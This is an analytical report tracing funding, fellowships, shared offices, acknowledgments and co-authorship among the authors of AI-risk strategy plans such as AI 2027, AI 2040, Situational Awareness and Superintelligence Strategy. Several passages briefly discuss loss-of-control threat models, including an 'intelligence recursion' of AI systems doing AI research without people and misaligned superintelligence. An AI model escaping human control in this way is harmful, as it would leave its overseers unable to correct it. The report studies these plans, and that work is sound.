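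The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its 2027 announcement, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes part-time training from January to March in how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. Horizon then helps fellows find a host and pays their salaries. The syllabus doesn't cover whether AI is dangerous, so any view the fellows share more likely comes from selection or from the people they meet than from the training.

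| Programme | Length | Pay | Size | Outcome, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks (winter 2027) | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | About 120 offers for summer 2026 | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| IAPS | Three months | $18,000 or $24,000 in total | Up to 45 in spring 2027 | Alumni at the AI Futures Project, the Future of Life Institute, RAND and elsewhere |
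| Horizon | Six months to two years | Base salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000 | More than 100 fellows and alumni | Over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs |

Three other programmes are linked to the AI Futures Project. RAND, a large think tank that advises the US government, has a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, which one of the 2024 IAPS fellows planned to join next. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs beginners with mentors for part-time research. The Atlas Fellowship offered students scholarships and a summer programme.

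MIRI and the AI companies draw on the same pool of people. Anthropic and MIRI both employ MATS alumni, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, and one of the 2025 IAPS fellows works on security governance at OpenAI. A company that provides a MATS mentor can watch a candidate work for three months before offering a job. These links are clearer between organisations than between their plans, since the MATS alumni at MIRI may not include anyone who drafted its treaty.

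### How the AI Futures Project recruited

Two of the authors of *AI 2040*, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead, held IAPS fellowships, and Halstead was also a MATS scholar.

Dean was in the first IAPS cohort, which finished in October 2024, six months before *AI 2027* came out. He studied how far world powers can monitor each other's AI development, and how the means of detecting violations of an AI treaty would affect their relations. The deal in *AI 2040* depends on that kind of monitoring, which makes it the best candidate for an idea that passed from a fellowship into one of the plans. But verification is an obvious problem for anyone who proposes a treaty, and MIRI's authors also had to address it.

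It is harder to tell which way influence ran in Halstead's case. IAPS listed him in 2025 as a MATS scholar "with the AI Futures Project", so he was already working with the project when he held the IAPS fellowship. He built a model of how fast AI capabilities grow, intended to inform proposals for international coordination. Through that work, he could have brought the project's assumptions to IAPS as easily as IAPS's assumptions to the project. His MATS training shouldn't count as an influence separate from his job, because the AI Futures Project was involved in both. Another 2025 fellow, Joshua Turner, spent his fellowship writing blog posts with the project, including one on technology for verifying AI agreements.

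Several of the AI Futures Project's staff came from organisations that train or house other people in the field. The project lists Lauren Mangla, its managing director, as a former executive director of SPAR who later helped decide on membership and events at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Nicole Sanna, the chief of staff, ran operations at Atlas. Neither was on the team page published with *AI 2027*, so there is no sign that they influenced the scenario. Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded Atlas, was on that page. He gave feedback throughout the writing and helped run the role-playing exercises that informed the scenario. At the time, he was also helping to manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation.

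AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, on the *AI 2027* website, recommends the Horizon, RAND and MATS programmes to readers who want to get involved. Someone alarmed by *AI 2027* could follow that advice, train at MATS under a mentor from the AI Futures Project, and then work there. It isn't clear how many people have done so, but anyone who did would have been convinced by *AI 2027* before the training started.

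### Shared offices

Constellation began as a project of Redwood Research, where *AI 2040* co-author Ryan Greenblatt works. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant for its office in Berkeley. People from roughly 20 organisations worked there, along with some of the funder's staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. A second grant, of $3.2 million, followed. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* describes Constellation as an independent research centre.

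People from different employers talk to each other in an office like this, and their affiliations on a paper would not show that contact. Sharing a building is still a weaker tie than sharing a team, since two organisations on the same floor may have nothing to do with each other. To count a shared office as a tie, an analyst would need to know which authors had desks there and when, but the grant pages give only the number of organisations.

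Lightcone Infrastructure, another nonprofit in Berkeley, runs an event venue called Lighthaven. Three of its staff designed and built the *AI 2027* website. Their work helped the scenario reach a large audience but did not supply its assumptions. Lightcone received $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2022 and another $3 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*.

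### Who pays

Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the training. In June 2024 it recommended $3.4 million for two rounds of MATS, according to its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Open Philanthropy lists three grants to Atlas totalling $8.8 million. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported larger grants to think tanks, OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND a further $2.5 million.

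| Recipient | Amount and date | Connection to a plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million (2017) | Published two of the plans |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million (late 2022) | Hendrycks co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| Constellation | $3 million (June 2023), then $3.2 million | Began at Redwood, where Greenblatt works |
| MATS | $3.4 million (June 2024) | Halstead was a scholar |
| Lightcone | $4.5 million (September 2022), $3 million (2023) | Built the *AI 2027* website |
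| Atlas | $5 million, $1.8 million and $2 million (the last in 2023) | Vollmer co-founded it |
| RAND | $5.5 million (April 2023), $10 million (May 2023), $2.5 million (2025) | *AI 2027* website recommends its fellowship |

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021, and told Politico that he would put any returns into his philanthropic work. His money has therefore reached organisations connected to the plans of OpenAI, Amodei, Hendrycks and the AI Futures Project. These plans differ in what they recommend, which ranges across continued development, deterrence and a negotiated slowdown. Some of the connections are old or weak. OpenAI received its grant, which Open Philanthropy says was for safety work, six years before Altman published his first plan.

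The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. It does not name the donor or give amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the donor also supports a rival plan. Much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and, with Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn commented on the manuscript of *Keep the Future Human*, according to its acknowledgements. He therefore has documented links to both Aguirre's plan, which would stop short of superintelligence, and *AI 2040*, which would eventually build it.

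### Whether money shapes the views or follows them

A funder can shape work by choosing its subject or commenting on the text. Open Philanthropy set the subject of its April 2023 grant to RAND, which was for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", although RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over the spending. RAND told Politico that strict rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions. Tallinn had a chance to affect Aguirre's text directly, but the acknowledgment does not show what he suggested or whether Aguirre took the advice.

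The views behind the AI Futures Project mostly came before its funding. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario before the project began, so donors could see roughly what they would be paying for. Their grants paid for staff to develop his approach, but can't explain why he held it.

Funding can give readers a false picture of expert opinion even when it changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 100 researchers think about AI separately, and 20 of them conclude that a catastrophe is likely. A funder worried about catastrophe pays ten of those 20 to write plans. Someone who reads only the ten plans will see unanimous agreement on a claim that 80 of the 100 researchers reject. To correct that impression, the reader would need to hear from the researchers who were not funded. Better records of who influenced whom would not help, because the ten reached their views independently.

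Shared funders could affect proposed remedies as well as beliefs about danger. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum discussion of Politico's article, a commenter relayed a claim by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore had written that many institutions in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, did not want to fund public advocacy for a pause because they could lose influence with AI companies. The claim is second-hand and cites no rejected grants. If it is true, proposals for a pause had less support than their rivals for reasons largely unrelated to their merits.

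### The dispute over fellows in Washington

Politico's main complaint was about the Horizon Fellowship. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first cohort, and by October 2023 it was helping to pay more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow covering AI or biosecurity. Fortune (2023) described this as "covertly wielding influence", but "covertly" is too strong, since Politico found some of the placements on Horizon's own website.

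In Politico's reporting, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that the network drew attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that it would promote licences for advanced AI, which only the largest companies could easily obtain. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest, and he pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

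Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had no financial motive and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the large companies most. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer fellows to particular congressional offices. He added in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. He gave examples of fellows' work largely unrelated to AI catastrophe, such as auditing AI tools for fairness and helping run a federal programme that distributed free COVID tests.

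The denial about screening is the weakest part of the reply. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. Asking for a shared interest is milder than testing belief, but it would still attract people who already agreed with the funder, at least for the first cohort.

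Politico's evidence about think tanks is more relevant to independence. In September 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) testified to a Senate panel about long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $15.5 million that spring and had given CSET a total of $97 million, starting before CSET's launch in 2019. Matheny had run CSET before he ran RAND. A senator could easily have assumed the two institutions were unrelated. Both think tanks say they control their own research, and the two men may well have formed their opinions separately, but the senators needed to know about the common funder to judge that for themselves.

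Newer criticism focuses on export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, written after August 2025, reported that two former fellows had worked on controls on chip sales to China, a policy many effective altruists favour. It also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon answered that host offices direct the fellows' work and that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. The Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. National-security hawks also favour export controls, so a fellow's support for them is weak evidence of who paid the fellow's salary.

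Horizon has found more donors since 2022, but it is uncertain how many are independent. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave the most, at $11.8 million (39%). The next two largest funders, National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them. Both pass on money from other donors, whose names need not appear in the filings.

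## Shared co-authors, draft readers and acknowledgments

Grants and fellowships connect organisations, but often don't show whether anyone discussed a particular plan. Acknowledgments are more specific, since most authors show a plan to other people before publishing it and many thank them by name. Authors follow no common standard for acknowledgments, so a name can mean months of work or a single unanswered email.

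### Four published lists

At least four of the thirteen plans came with a list of named helpers.

| Plan | People named | What the author thanks them for | Helpers left unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 79 | Reviewing the text | The rest of "hundreds" of reviewers |
| *Situational Awareness* | 9 | "Formative discussions" | "Many others", and the friends who read drafts |
| OpenAI (2023) | 10 | Reviewing drafts | "The OpenAI team" |
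| *Keep the Future Human* | 10 | Comments on the manuscript | None mentioned |

*AI 2027* lists 79 reviewers in 78 entries, one of which is a couple. AI Futures Project says that hundreds of people reviewed the text and that these 79 are the ones who agreed to be mentioned publicly. Reviewers whose employers might dislike the scenario had a reason to decline, so the list probably understates how many worked at AI companies.

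The list gives no affiliations, and some of the people on it have changed jobs since April 2025. Joe Carlsmith and Lukas Finnveden were both at Open Philanthropy then, but Carlsmith now works at Anthropic and Finnveden went to Redwood. Holden Karnofsky had already moved to Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were at Redwood, Malo Bourgon ran MIRI, Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, and William MacAskill was at Forethought.

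Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Steven Adler and Daniel Kokotajlo all left OpenAI in 2024. The first three were Kokotajlo's colleagues before they read his drafts, so an analyst who lists each of them under both employment and draft reading counts one relationship twice.

The list also includes people who doubted the scenario's premises. The team asked for comments from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that current methods will not get to human-level AI any time soon. Aschenbrenner also cites Marcus in *Situational Awareness*, but he makes fun of his forecasts, describing him as someone who kept predicting limits that the next model overcame. A program that searched both documents for shared names would record a link between them despite this difference.

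Another draft reader, Zvi Mowshowitz, later collected the public reactions to *AI 2040*. So some of the commentary on the second plan comes from people who helped with the first.

Aschenbrenner thanks nine people by name for discussions that formed his views. He also thanks the friends who read his drafts, but doesn't name them. The discussions may matter more for tracing assumptions, because a draft reader usually arrives after the author has settled on a premise, while someone who talks to the author a year earlier can supply it.

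Three of the nine, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Collin Burns, had worked with Aschenbrenner on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Avital Balwit worked for Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Burns also has an indirect link to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan about deterrence. Aschenbrenner mentions that his friends "Dan and Collin" made MMLU, a test of AI models' general knowledge, and Dan is Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. This report does not count the friendship as a tie, and the benchmark only connects Hendrycks to Burns, who wrote neither plan. Such indirect links are easy to find in a small field and prove very little.

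A more varied group read drafts of OpenAI's 2023 plan. Sam Altman thanked Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb, and Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, executives at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. He also thanked Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board, and Karnofsky, who had sat on it earlier. The other four were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Allan Dafoe of DeepMind, Nate Soares of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI. Most of the ten therefore had past or present ties to OpenAI through investment, board membership or employment.

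Altman also thanked "the OpenAI team", which could include Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo, who all worked at OpenAI in February 2023 and matter to other plans. If Kokotajlo read the draft, its reviewers included a future author of two rival plans, though the acknowledgments don't name him.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre thanks ten people for comments, none of whom appears on the other three lists. Two of them, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, and several others worked there. The lack of overlap is some evidence that the plan developed separately from its rivals, but it doesn't show outside scrutiny, because close colleagues are likely to share an author's blind spots.

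Keep The Future Human also acknowledges Claude and ChatGPT, which Aguirre used for some editing and for red-teaming (looking for weaknesses in an argument), work that draft readers also do. The other three lists don't mention a language model. If several authors had the same model check their arguments, they would share a draft reader that a search for human names would miss.

### Names on more than one list

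The four lists contain 108 names, which belong to 104 people. Only three people appear more than once.

| Person | *AI 2027* | *Situational Awareness* | OpenAI (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Reviewed the text | Formative discussions | Reviewed drafts |
| Carl Shulman | Reviewed the text | Formative discussions | |
| Helen Toner | Reviewed the text | | Reviewed drafts |

Only three of the 104 names are shared, but the *AI 2027* list supplies most of the 104, which lowers the proportion. Two of Aschenbrenner's nine names and two of Altman's ten also appear on that list, or about one in five. A very long list is more likely to include any given person, however, so neither proportion is quite a fair measure of the overlap.

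Karnofsky is the only person on three lists, those for *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and OpenAI's plan. *AI 2027* also shares Shulman with *Situational Awareness* and Toner with OpenAI's plan, but Karnofsky is the only named helper that *Situational Awareness* and OpenAI's plan have in common.

The authors could have picked up his views from his published essays, but his name on the lists shows that he also had a chance to argue for them directly. He may not have raised the same views each time, and the authors may not have been persuaded.

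Shulman is a better candidate for the source of a shared premise. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both depend on AI taking over AI research and speeding it up enormously, and Shulman has written and spoken about that possibility for many years. The evidence of his influence is stronger for Aschenbrenner, who credits Shulman with helping to form his views. Kokotajlo had been forecasting AI progress in public since 2021, and Shulman reviewed *AI 2027* only after a draft existed. If Shulman influenced Kokotajlo's basic outlook, he probably did so earlier and in some other way.

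### Readers who wrote rival plans

Two plans that share a draft reader are connected only through that reader. The connection is more direct when someone who helped with one plan was also an author of another, which happened at least eight times.

| Person | Plan they helped with | Plan they co-wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tolga Bilge | *AI 2027* | *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) |
| David Kasten | *AI 2027* | *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) |
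| David Abecassis | *AI 2027* | MIRI's draft treaty (2025) |
| Neel Nanda | *AI 2027* | Google DeepMind's plan (April 2025) |
| Ryan Greenblatt | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* (July 2026) |
| Allan Dafoe | OpenAI (2023) | Google DeepMind's plan (April 2025) |
| Nate Soares | OpenAI (2023) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) |
| Dan Hendrycks | *AI 2040* | *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) |

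Bilge was a forecaster for *AI 2027* as well as a reader. AI Futures Project credits the company FutureSearch with "independent forecasting" on AI timelines, how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research, and company revenue, and thanks four forecasters, including Bilge. By then he had already published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. His forecasts were independent in that he was outside the project, and nothing suggests that his policy views distorted them. But *AI 2027* and *A Narrow Path* are not fully separate sources on when dangerous AI might arrive, because Bilge worked on both.

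*AI 2027* also singles out Abecassis and Lisa Thiergart for ideas and feedback early in the project, when they could affect its content. Abecassis wrote an alternative branch of the scenario and later co-wrote the draft treaty for MIRI. Thomas Larsen is a second documented link between MIRI and *AI 2027*, since he had worked at MIRI before he helped to write the scenario.

The dates limit which way ideas could have travelled. *A Narrow Path* came out six months before *AI 2027*, so Bilge and Kasten could have brought its assumptions to the scenario, but commenting on the scenario cannot have shaped their own plan unless they saw it very early. Abecassis worked on *AI 2027* before the treaty, so he could have taken something from the scenario to the treaty. There is little to infer from Nanda's involvement about influence in either direction, because the two documents came out in the same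 month and he was one of about thirty authors at Google DeepMind.

These eight people connect eight of the thirteen plans in a single group, which includes plans for a halt, a negotiated slowdown, deterrence and continued development. But only Google DeepMind's plan, through Dafoe and Nanda, links OpenAI's plan and the MIRI book to the rest. One chain runs from a MIRI author's comments on a draft, through two colleagues at DeepMind, to a scenario published two years later, which is too indirect to support much of a conclusion.

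### Authors in common

No listed author has signed plans from two organisations. Within single organisations, Altman signed both of OpenAI's plans, and four people wrote both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*.

All five *AI 2027* authors worked on AI Futures Project's later plan, *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean are among its six named authors, and Scott Alexander contributed without a byline.

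Alexander mainly worked on the prose of both plans. The other four wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and he volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style. For *AI 2040*, he says in Astral Codex Ten that he called the recommended speed of AI progress the "Golden Path" in one draft, but other team members removed the phrase. The bylines credit him equally with Larsen on *AI 2027* and not at all on *AI 2040*, which seems wrong in both cases.

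Brendan Halstead and Greenblatt are the two new authors on *AI 2040*. Halstead joined the AI Futures Project's staff. Greenblatt isn't on its staff list, and he is the only one of the first document's 79 reviewers to become one of the second's six authors. His case shows that reviewing a draft can lead to a much closer collaboration, although the 2025 list of reviewers gave no indication that his would.

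Staff of rival companies have also signed the same statements. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Amodei titled his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The similar title suggests that he had the letter in mind, which would be slight evidence that the signatories influenced a plan. Signing the same letter is a weak tie between signatories, since 1,100 people cannot all have drafted it or even met.

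### Soares's comments on Altman's draft

Acknowledgments almost never show what a reader said about a draft. The exception among the four lists is *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman sent Soares a draft, Soares commented on it, and Altman thanked him in the published version. Soares then published his comments alongside the draft and the final text, withholding some of the draft's wording at Altman's request.

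Altman and Soares agreed on more than their later plans suggest. Altman wrote in his draft that OpenAI would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential, meaning they threaten humanity's survival, and Soares wrote "hooray". Soares also endorsed a warning that a misaligned superintelligence could cause grievous harm, and agreed with Altman that AI able to accelerate its own progress might bring about major changes surprisingly quickly.

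That last passage is the premise that many of the plans share. It was in Altman's draft before Soares commented, and Soares already believed it. Their exchange therefore cannot explain why both men hold it, even though their contact would look like an explanation in a list of ties.

Their main disagreement was about releasing AI in steps. Altman argued that releasing weaker systems first would let society adapt and OpenAI learn, so that humanity would have more than one chance to get AGI right. Soares expected a sharp jump in capability that gradual releases would do little to smooth out. He also suspected that the argument was a rationalisation for continuing the fun work of building more capable systems, which he thought was bad for everyone.

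Soares had two other major objections. He thought capability was so far ahead of alignment that researchers would need many years to catch up even if capability progress stopped that day. He also thought it reckless to share early AGI widely, and compared doing so to putting a nuclear bomb in every household.

Altman changed some of the passages that Soares had criticised and left others alone.

| Subject | Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Published version |
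|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AGI | To amplify human will | A good future takes more than giving everyone more power | To amplify humanity |
| Releasing weaker systems first | Avoids having one shot at getting it right | Does not help with the one-shot problems he expected | Minimises one-shot situations |
| Safety and capability | Progress on the two often has to come together | At the current ratio of capability to alignment, "we die" | Same, plus a sentence saying that the ratio of safety to capability progress must increase |
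| OpenAI's approach to alignment research | A sentence referring back to it | Basically fails unless the early systems are already very aligned | Sentence deleted |
| A gradual transition | Better than a sudden one | Gradual release will not make the transition gradual | Unchanged |
| Access and governance | Widely and fairly shared | Dangerous in the short term | Unchanged |

The added sentence about the ratio is the change most likely to reflect Soares's influence, because he had used the same word for the same concern. The deletion is weaker evidence, because Altman removed a sentence that Soares disliked but kept the idea elsewhere in the published version, which still says that OpenAI plans to use AI to help come up with better alignment techniques.

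Altman also edited passages that Soares had approved of, and cut one that described AGI as a shared triumph for humanity. Of the 23 passages Soares reproduced, he simply approved of nine and questioned or qualified the other 14. Altman changed or cut five of the nine and ten of the 14.

If Soares's objections had made no difference, Altman would have edited both groups at about the same rate, and roughly eight of the 14 would have changed. So the objections can account for perhaps two extra edits. The numbers are too small to be strong evidence, and some of the edits are trivial, such as changing "increasingly more cautious" to "increasingly cautious". Nine other named people also reviewed drafts, and any of them could have asked for the same changes.

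From the edits, Soares similarly concluded that Altman had deleted or rephrased text to leave room for more views, sometimes including Soares's, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind on the important disagreements. Soares had hoped for a back-and-forth but did not get one. He partly blamed his own politeness, since his small expressions of approval may have made the disagreements look minor. He therefore added blunter versions of his comments, writing in one that OpenAI was on track "to get everyone killed".

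Edits like this make it harder to compare plans by their wording, because two texts can converge when an author softens the sentences a critic objected to. When Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize", he made the claim easier for Soares to accept and brought the text of his plan slightly closer to MIRI's. By Soares's account, Altman's beliefs had hardly changed.

### What a thank-you proves

An acknowledgment can be evidence of four things, and each takes more to establish than the one before.

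| What happened | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A name on a list | Karnofsky, on three lists |
| Comment | Disclosure of what the reader said | Soares's notes on Altman's draft |
| Influence | A change that follows the comment and has no likelier cause | Probably OpenAI's sentence about the ratio of safety to capability progress |
| Agreement | The reader's own statement | Soares, on treating the risks as existential |

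Based on the lists alone, nearly all of the 104 people can be placed only in the first row. When an author thanks someone for "comments", a reader of the plan can't tell whether that person corrected a footnote or refuted the main argument. Agreement doesn't always require influence, either. Soares and Altman agreed about self-accelerating AI before they discussed the draft.

Thanking a critic can also make the author look good. A casual reader who saw Soares's name in the acknowledgments of OpenAI's plan in February 2023 might well have assumed that MIRI was broadly comfortable with it. Soares corrected that impression in a post, but most people thanked in acknowledgments never publish anything about what they told the author.

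Hendrycks is a rare case of a draft reader who complained in public. *AI 2040* relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware if the deal broke down. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan did not mention mutual assured AI malfunction, a more general idea "from Schmidt, Wang, and me". Those co-authors identify the commenter as Hendrycks. He said he had raised the omission before publication, and that it would count as plagiarism in any other context. He also noted that the plan did cite other proposals, including *A Narrow Path*.

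The project apologised for an oversight and promised to add a footnote. So Hendrycks had contact and made a comment, but it had no effect until he repeated it publicly. This doesn't show whether his earlier paper influenced the plan. The two ideas are certainly close, but both take their names from the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, and anyone thinking about a standoff between great powers might start there. In its apology, the project conceded that it should have cited the paper, but not that the idea came from it.

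People can work on a plan for months without agreeing with it. In the same discussion, a staff member at Lightcone, the nonprofit that built the *AI 2027* website, said that they and several colleagues had spent many months on *AI 2040*. The staff member called it a tremendous contribution and the best plan anyone had written up in such detail, but not the best plan they had seen. They would rather try to delay superintelligence for more than 25 years, or slow progress mainly by restricting the supply of computing power.

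AI Futures Project has come closer than any other group in the sample to defining influence. When it published *AI 2027*, it offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast so much that it would have written a substantially different scenario. A record of who collected the $250 would be much better evidence of influence than the 79 names, because the project would have paid only after deciding that a particular argument had changed its mind.

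The project's largest set of contacts, the players in its tabletop exercise, does not appear on any list. The exercise, which the project ran before and after writing *AI 2027*, is a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies during the development of AGI. By its own count, the project had run it more than 30 times, with room for 8 to 14 players each time, or roughly 240 to 420 places in total. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

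Each game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that is better at coding than any human and China has stolen a copy. Players can argue about everything that happens next, but they have to accept this starting position for four hours. The games seem to spread a premise more effectively than draft reviews do, since a reviewer can reject the premise on page one. The project says the games have also informed its own thinking, so it may have adopted some of the players' assumptions.

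Organisations also share drafts with one another without this appearing in the acknowledgments. A few months before Altman's plan, MIRI's Rob Bensinger published a post on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. They praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment research, although they disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans of their own. A commenter asked why MIRI had not shown the companies a draft first. Bensinger answered that MIRI had sent them many other drafts and expected to send more.

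Bensinger did not want this to become an obligation. He argued that private review can settle disagreements out of sight and leave the public with a smooth final text that hides how people reached it. Another commenter replied that MIRI's staff were paid and well known, so they could have contacted the companies with little effort, and doing so might have improved the post. Both points have some merit, but Bensinger's matters more for judging independence. Outsiders can see who changed their mind and why when two groups argue in public, but if the groups exchange drafts privately, outsiders may see two plans that agree on a premise without knowing that one group talked the other into it.

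## Authors of national-security plans and of plans from outside AI safety

Most of the people who exchange drafts with MIRI, the AI Futures Project and the AI companies already work on AI risk. Two plans in the sample should be further removed from that group. *Superintelligence Strategy* has a former chief executive of Google and the then head of a company that sells AI to the US military among its authors. Two Princeton computer scientists wrote *AI as Normal Technology* to argue against basing policy on superintelligence.

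Two documents outside the sample are useful for comparison because they show how people in national security came to think about very capable AI. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on five national-security problems that AGI would create, and in July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. Neither describes a route to superintelligence, so they are not among the thirteen plans.

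### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Dan Hendrycks works in AI safety as director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Open Philanthropy has funded. Altman and Amodei both signed CAIS's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hendrycks has also advised two AI companies, Elon Musk's xAI and Alexandr Wang's Scale AI. CAIS and Scale AI had jointly released a test for AI models before Hendrycks and Wang wrote a plan together.

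Eric Schmidt ran Google before chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. He then founded a think tank to carry on the commission's work. The commission's 2021 final report focused mainly on competition with China, military uses of AI, chips and the supply of skilled people. Schmidt also started a company that makes military drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for more drone manufacturing, so he had a commercial reason to favour at least one of its recommendations.

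Wang co-founded Scale AI in 2016. The company labels training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, and also sells to the military. He moved to Meta three months after the plan came out, too late for that job to have shaped it.

None of the three has a documented job at MIRI, the AI Futures Project, OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood. Schmidt was Google's executive chairman when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but that tie is about as weak as Altman's to a junior researcher at OpenAI. Based on employment alone, the plan looks nearly independent.

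In the acknowledgments of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) thank Adam Khoja for his close involvement in creating the paper, Suryansh Mehta for analysis and drafting, and three other people for contributing to the draft. Several of these five worked at CAIS, Hendrycks's organisation, which evidently did much of the work. Outsiders can't tell how the three listed authors divided the work, but Schmidt and Wang may have written less than the byline suggests.

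*Superintelligence Strategy* had draft readers from both national security and AI safety. Iskander Rehman is a historian of military strategy, and Jim Shinn is a former Pentagon official. On the AI safety side, Andrew Critch once worked at MIRI, and Aidan O'Gara also reviewed *AI 2027*. At least two of the readers, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, also commented on Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which came out in the same month. Aguirre's plan had no named reader in common with *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* or OpenAI's 2023 plan.

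The plan's 52 references are better evidence of where its ideas came from. On rivalry between states, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Graham Allison on rising powers, James Fearon on why states go to war, and a history of American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. They compare their own approach to Herman Kahn's analysis of nuclear war. Four of the references are RAND publications, including Mitre and Predd's paper.

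The plan's section on losing control of AI has only four references: a paper by Hendrycks on why natural selection would favour AIs over humans, a *New Yorker* article, a 1973 paper on planning problems, and a report by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The section's central idea is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The plan warns that if anyone attempts this at full speed with today's safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default". It cites no source for that claim, although its deterrence strategy depends heavily on it.

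Hendrycks and his co-authors illustrate the recursion with an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. Even a tenfold speed-up, they write, would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Aschenbrenner had made a very similar estimate nine months earlier, but they cite his essay only in an appendix, as an aggressive call to seize a strategic monopoly. In the same passage, they reject Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", a drastic use of AI by one group to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. They trace the recursion itself to Alan Turing and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion decades before MIRI existed.

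They also draw on MIRI in a less hostile way, by citing a 2024 report on verifying AI agreements by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Scher later led the drafting of MIRI's treaty, and Thiergart gave the *AI 2027* team early ideas, so this one reference connects the deterrence plan to two others. But a citation is weak evidence of influence. The plan also cites work on immigration co-written by Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Fellowship, which is no reason to conclude that Horizon shaped the plan.

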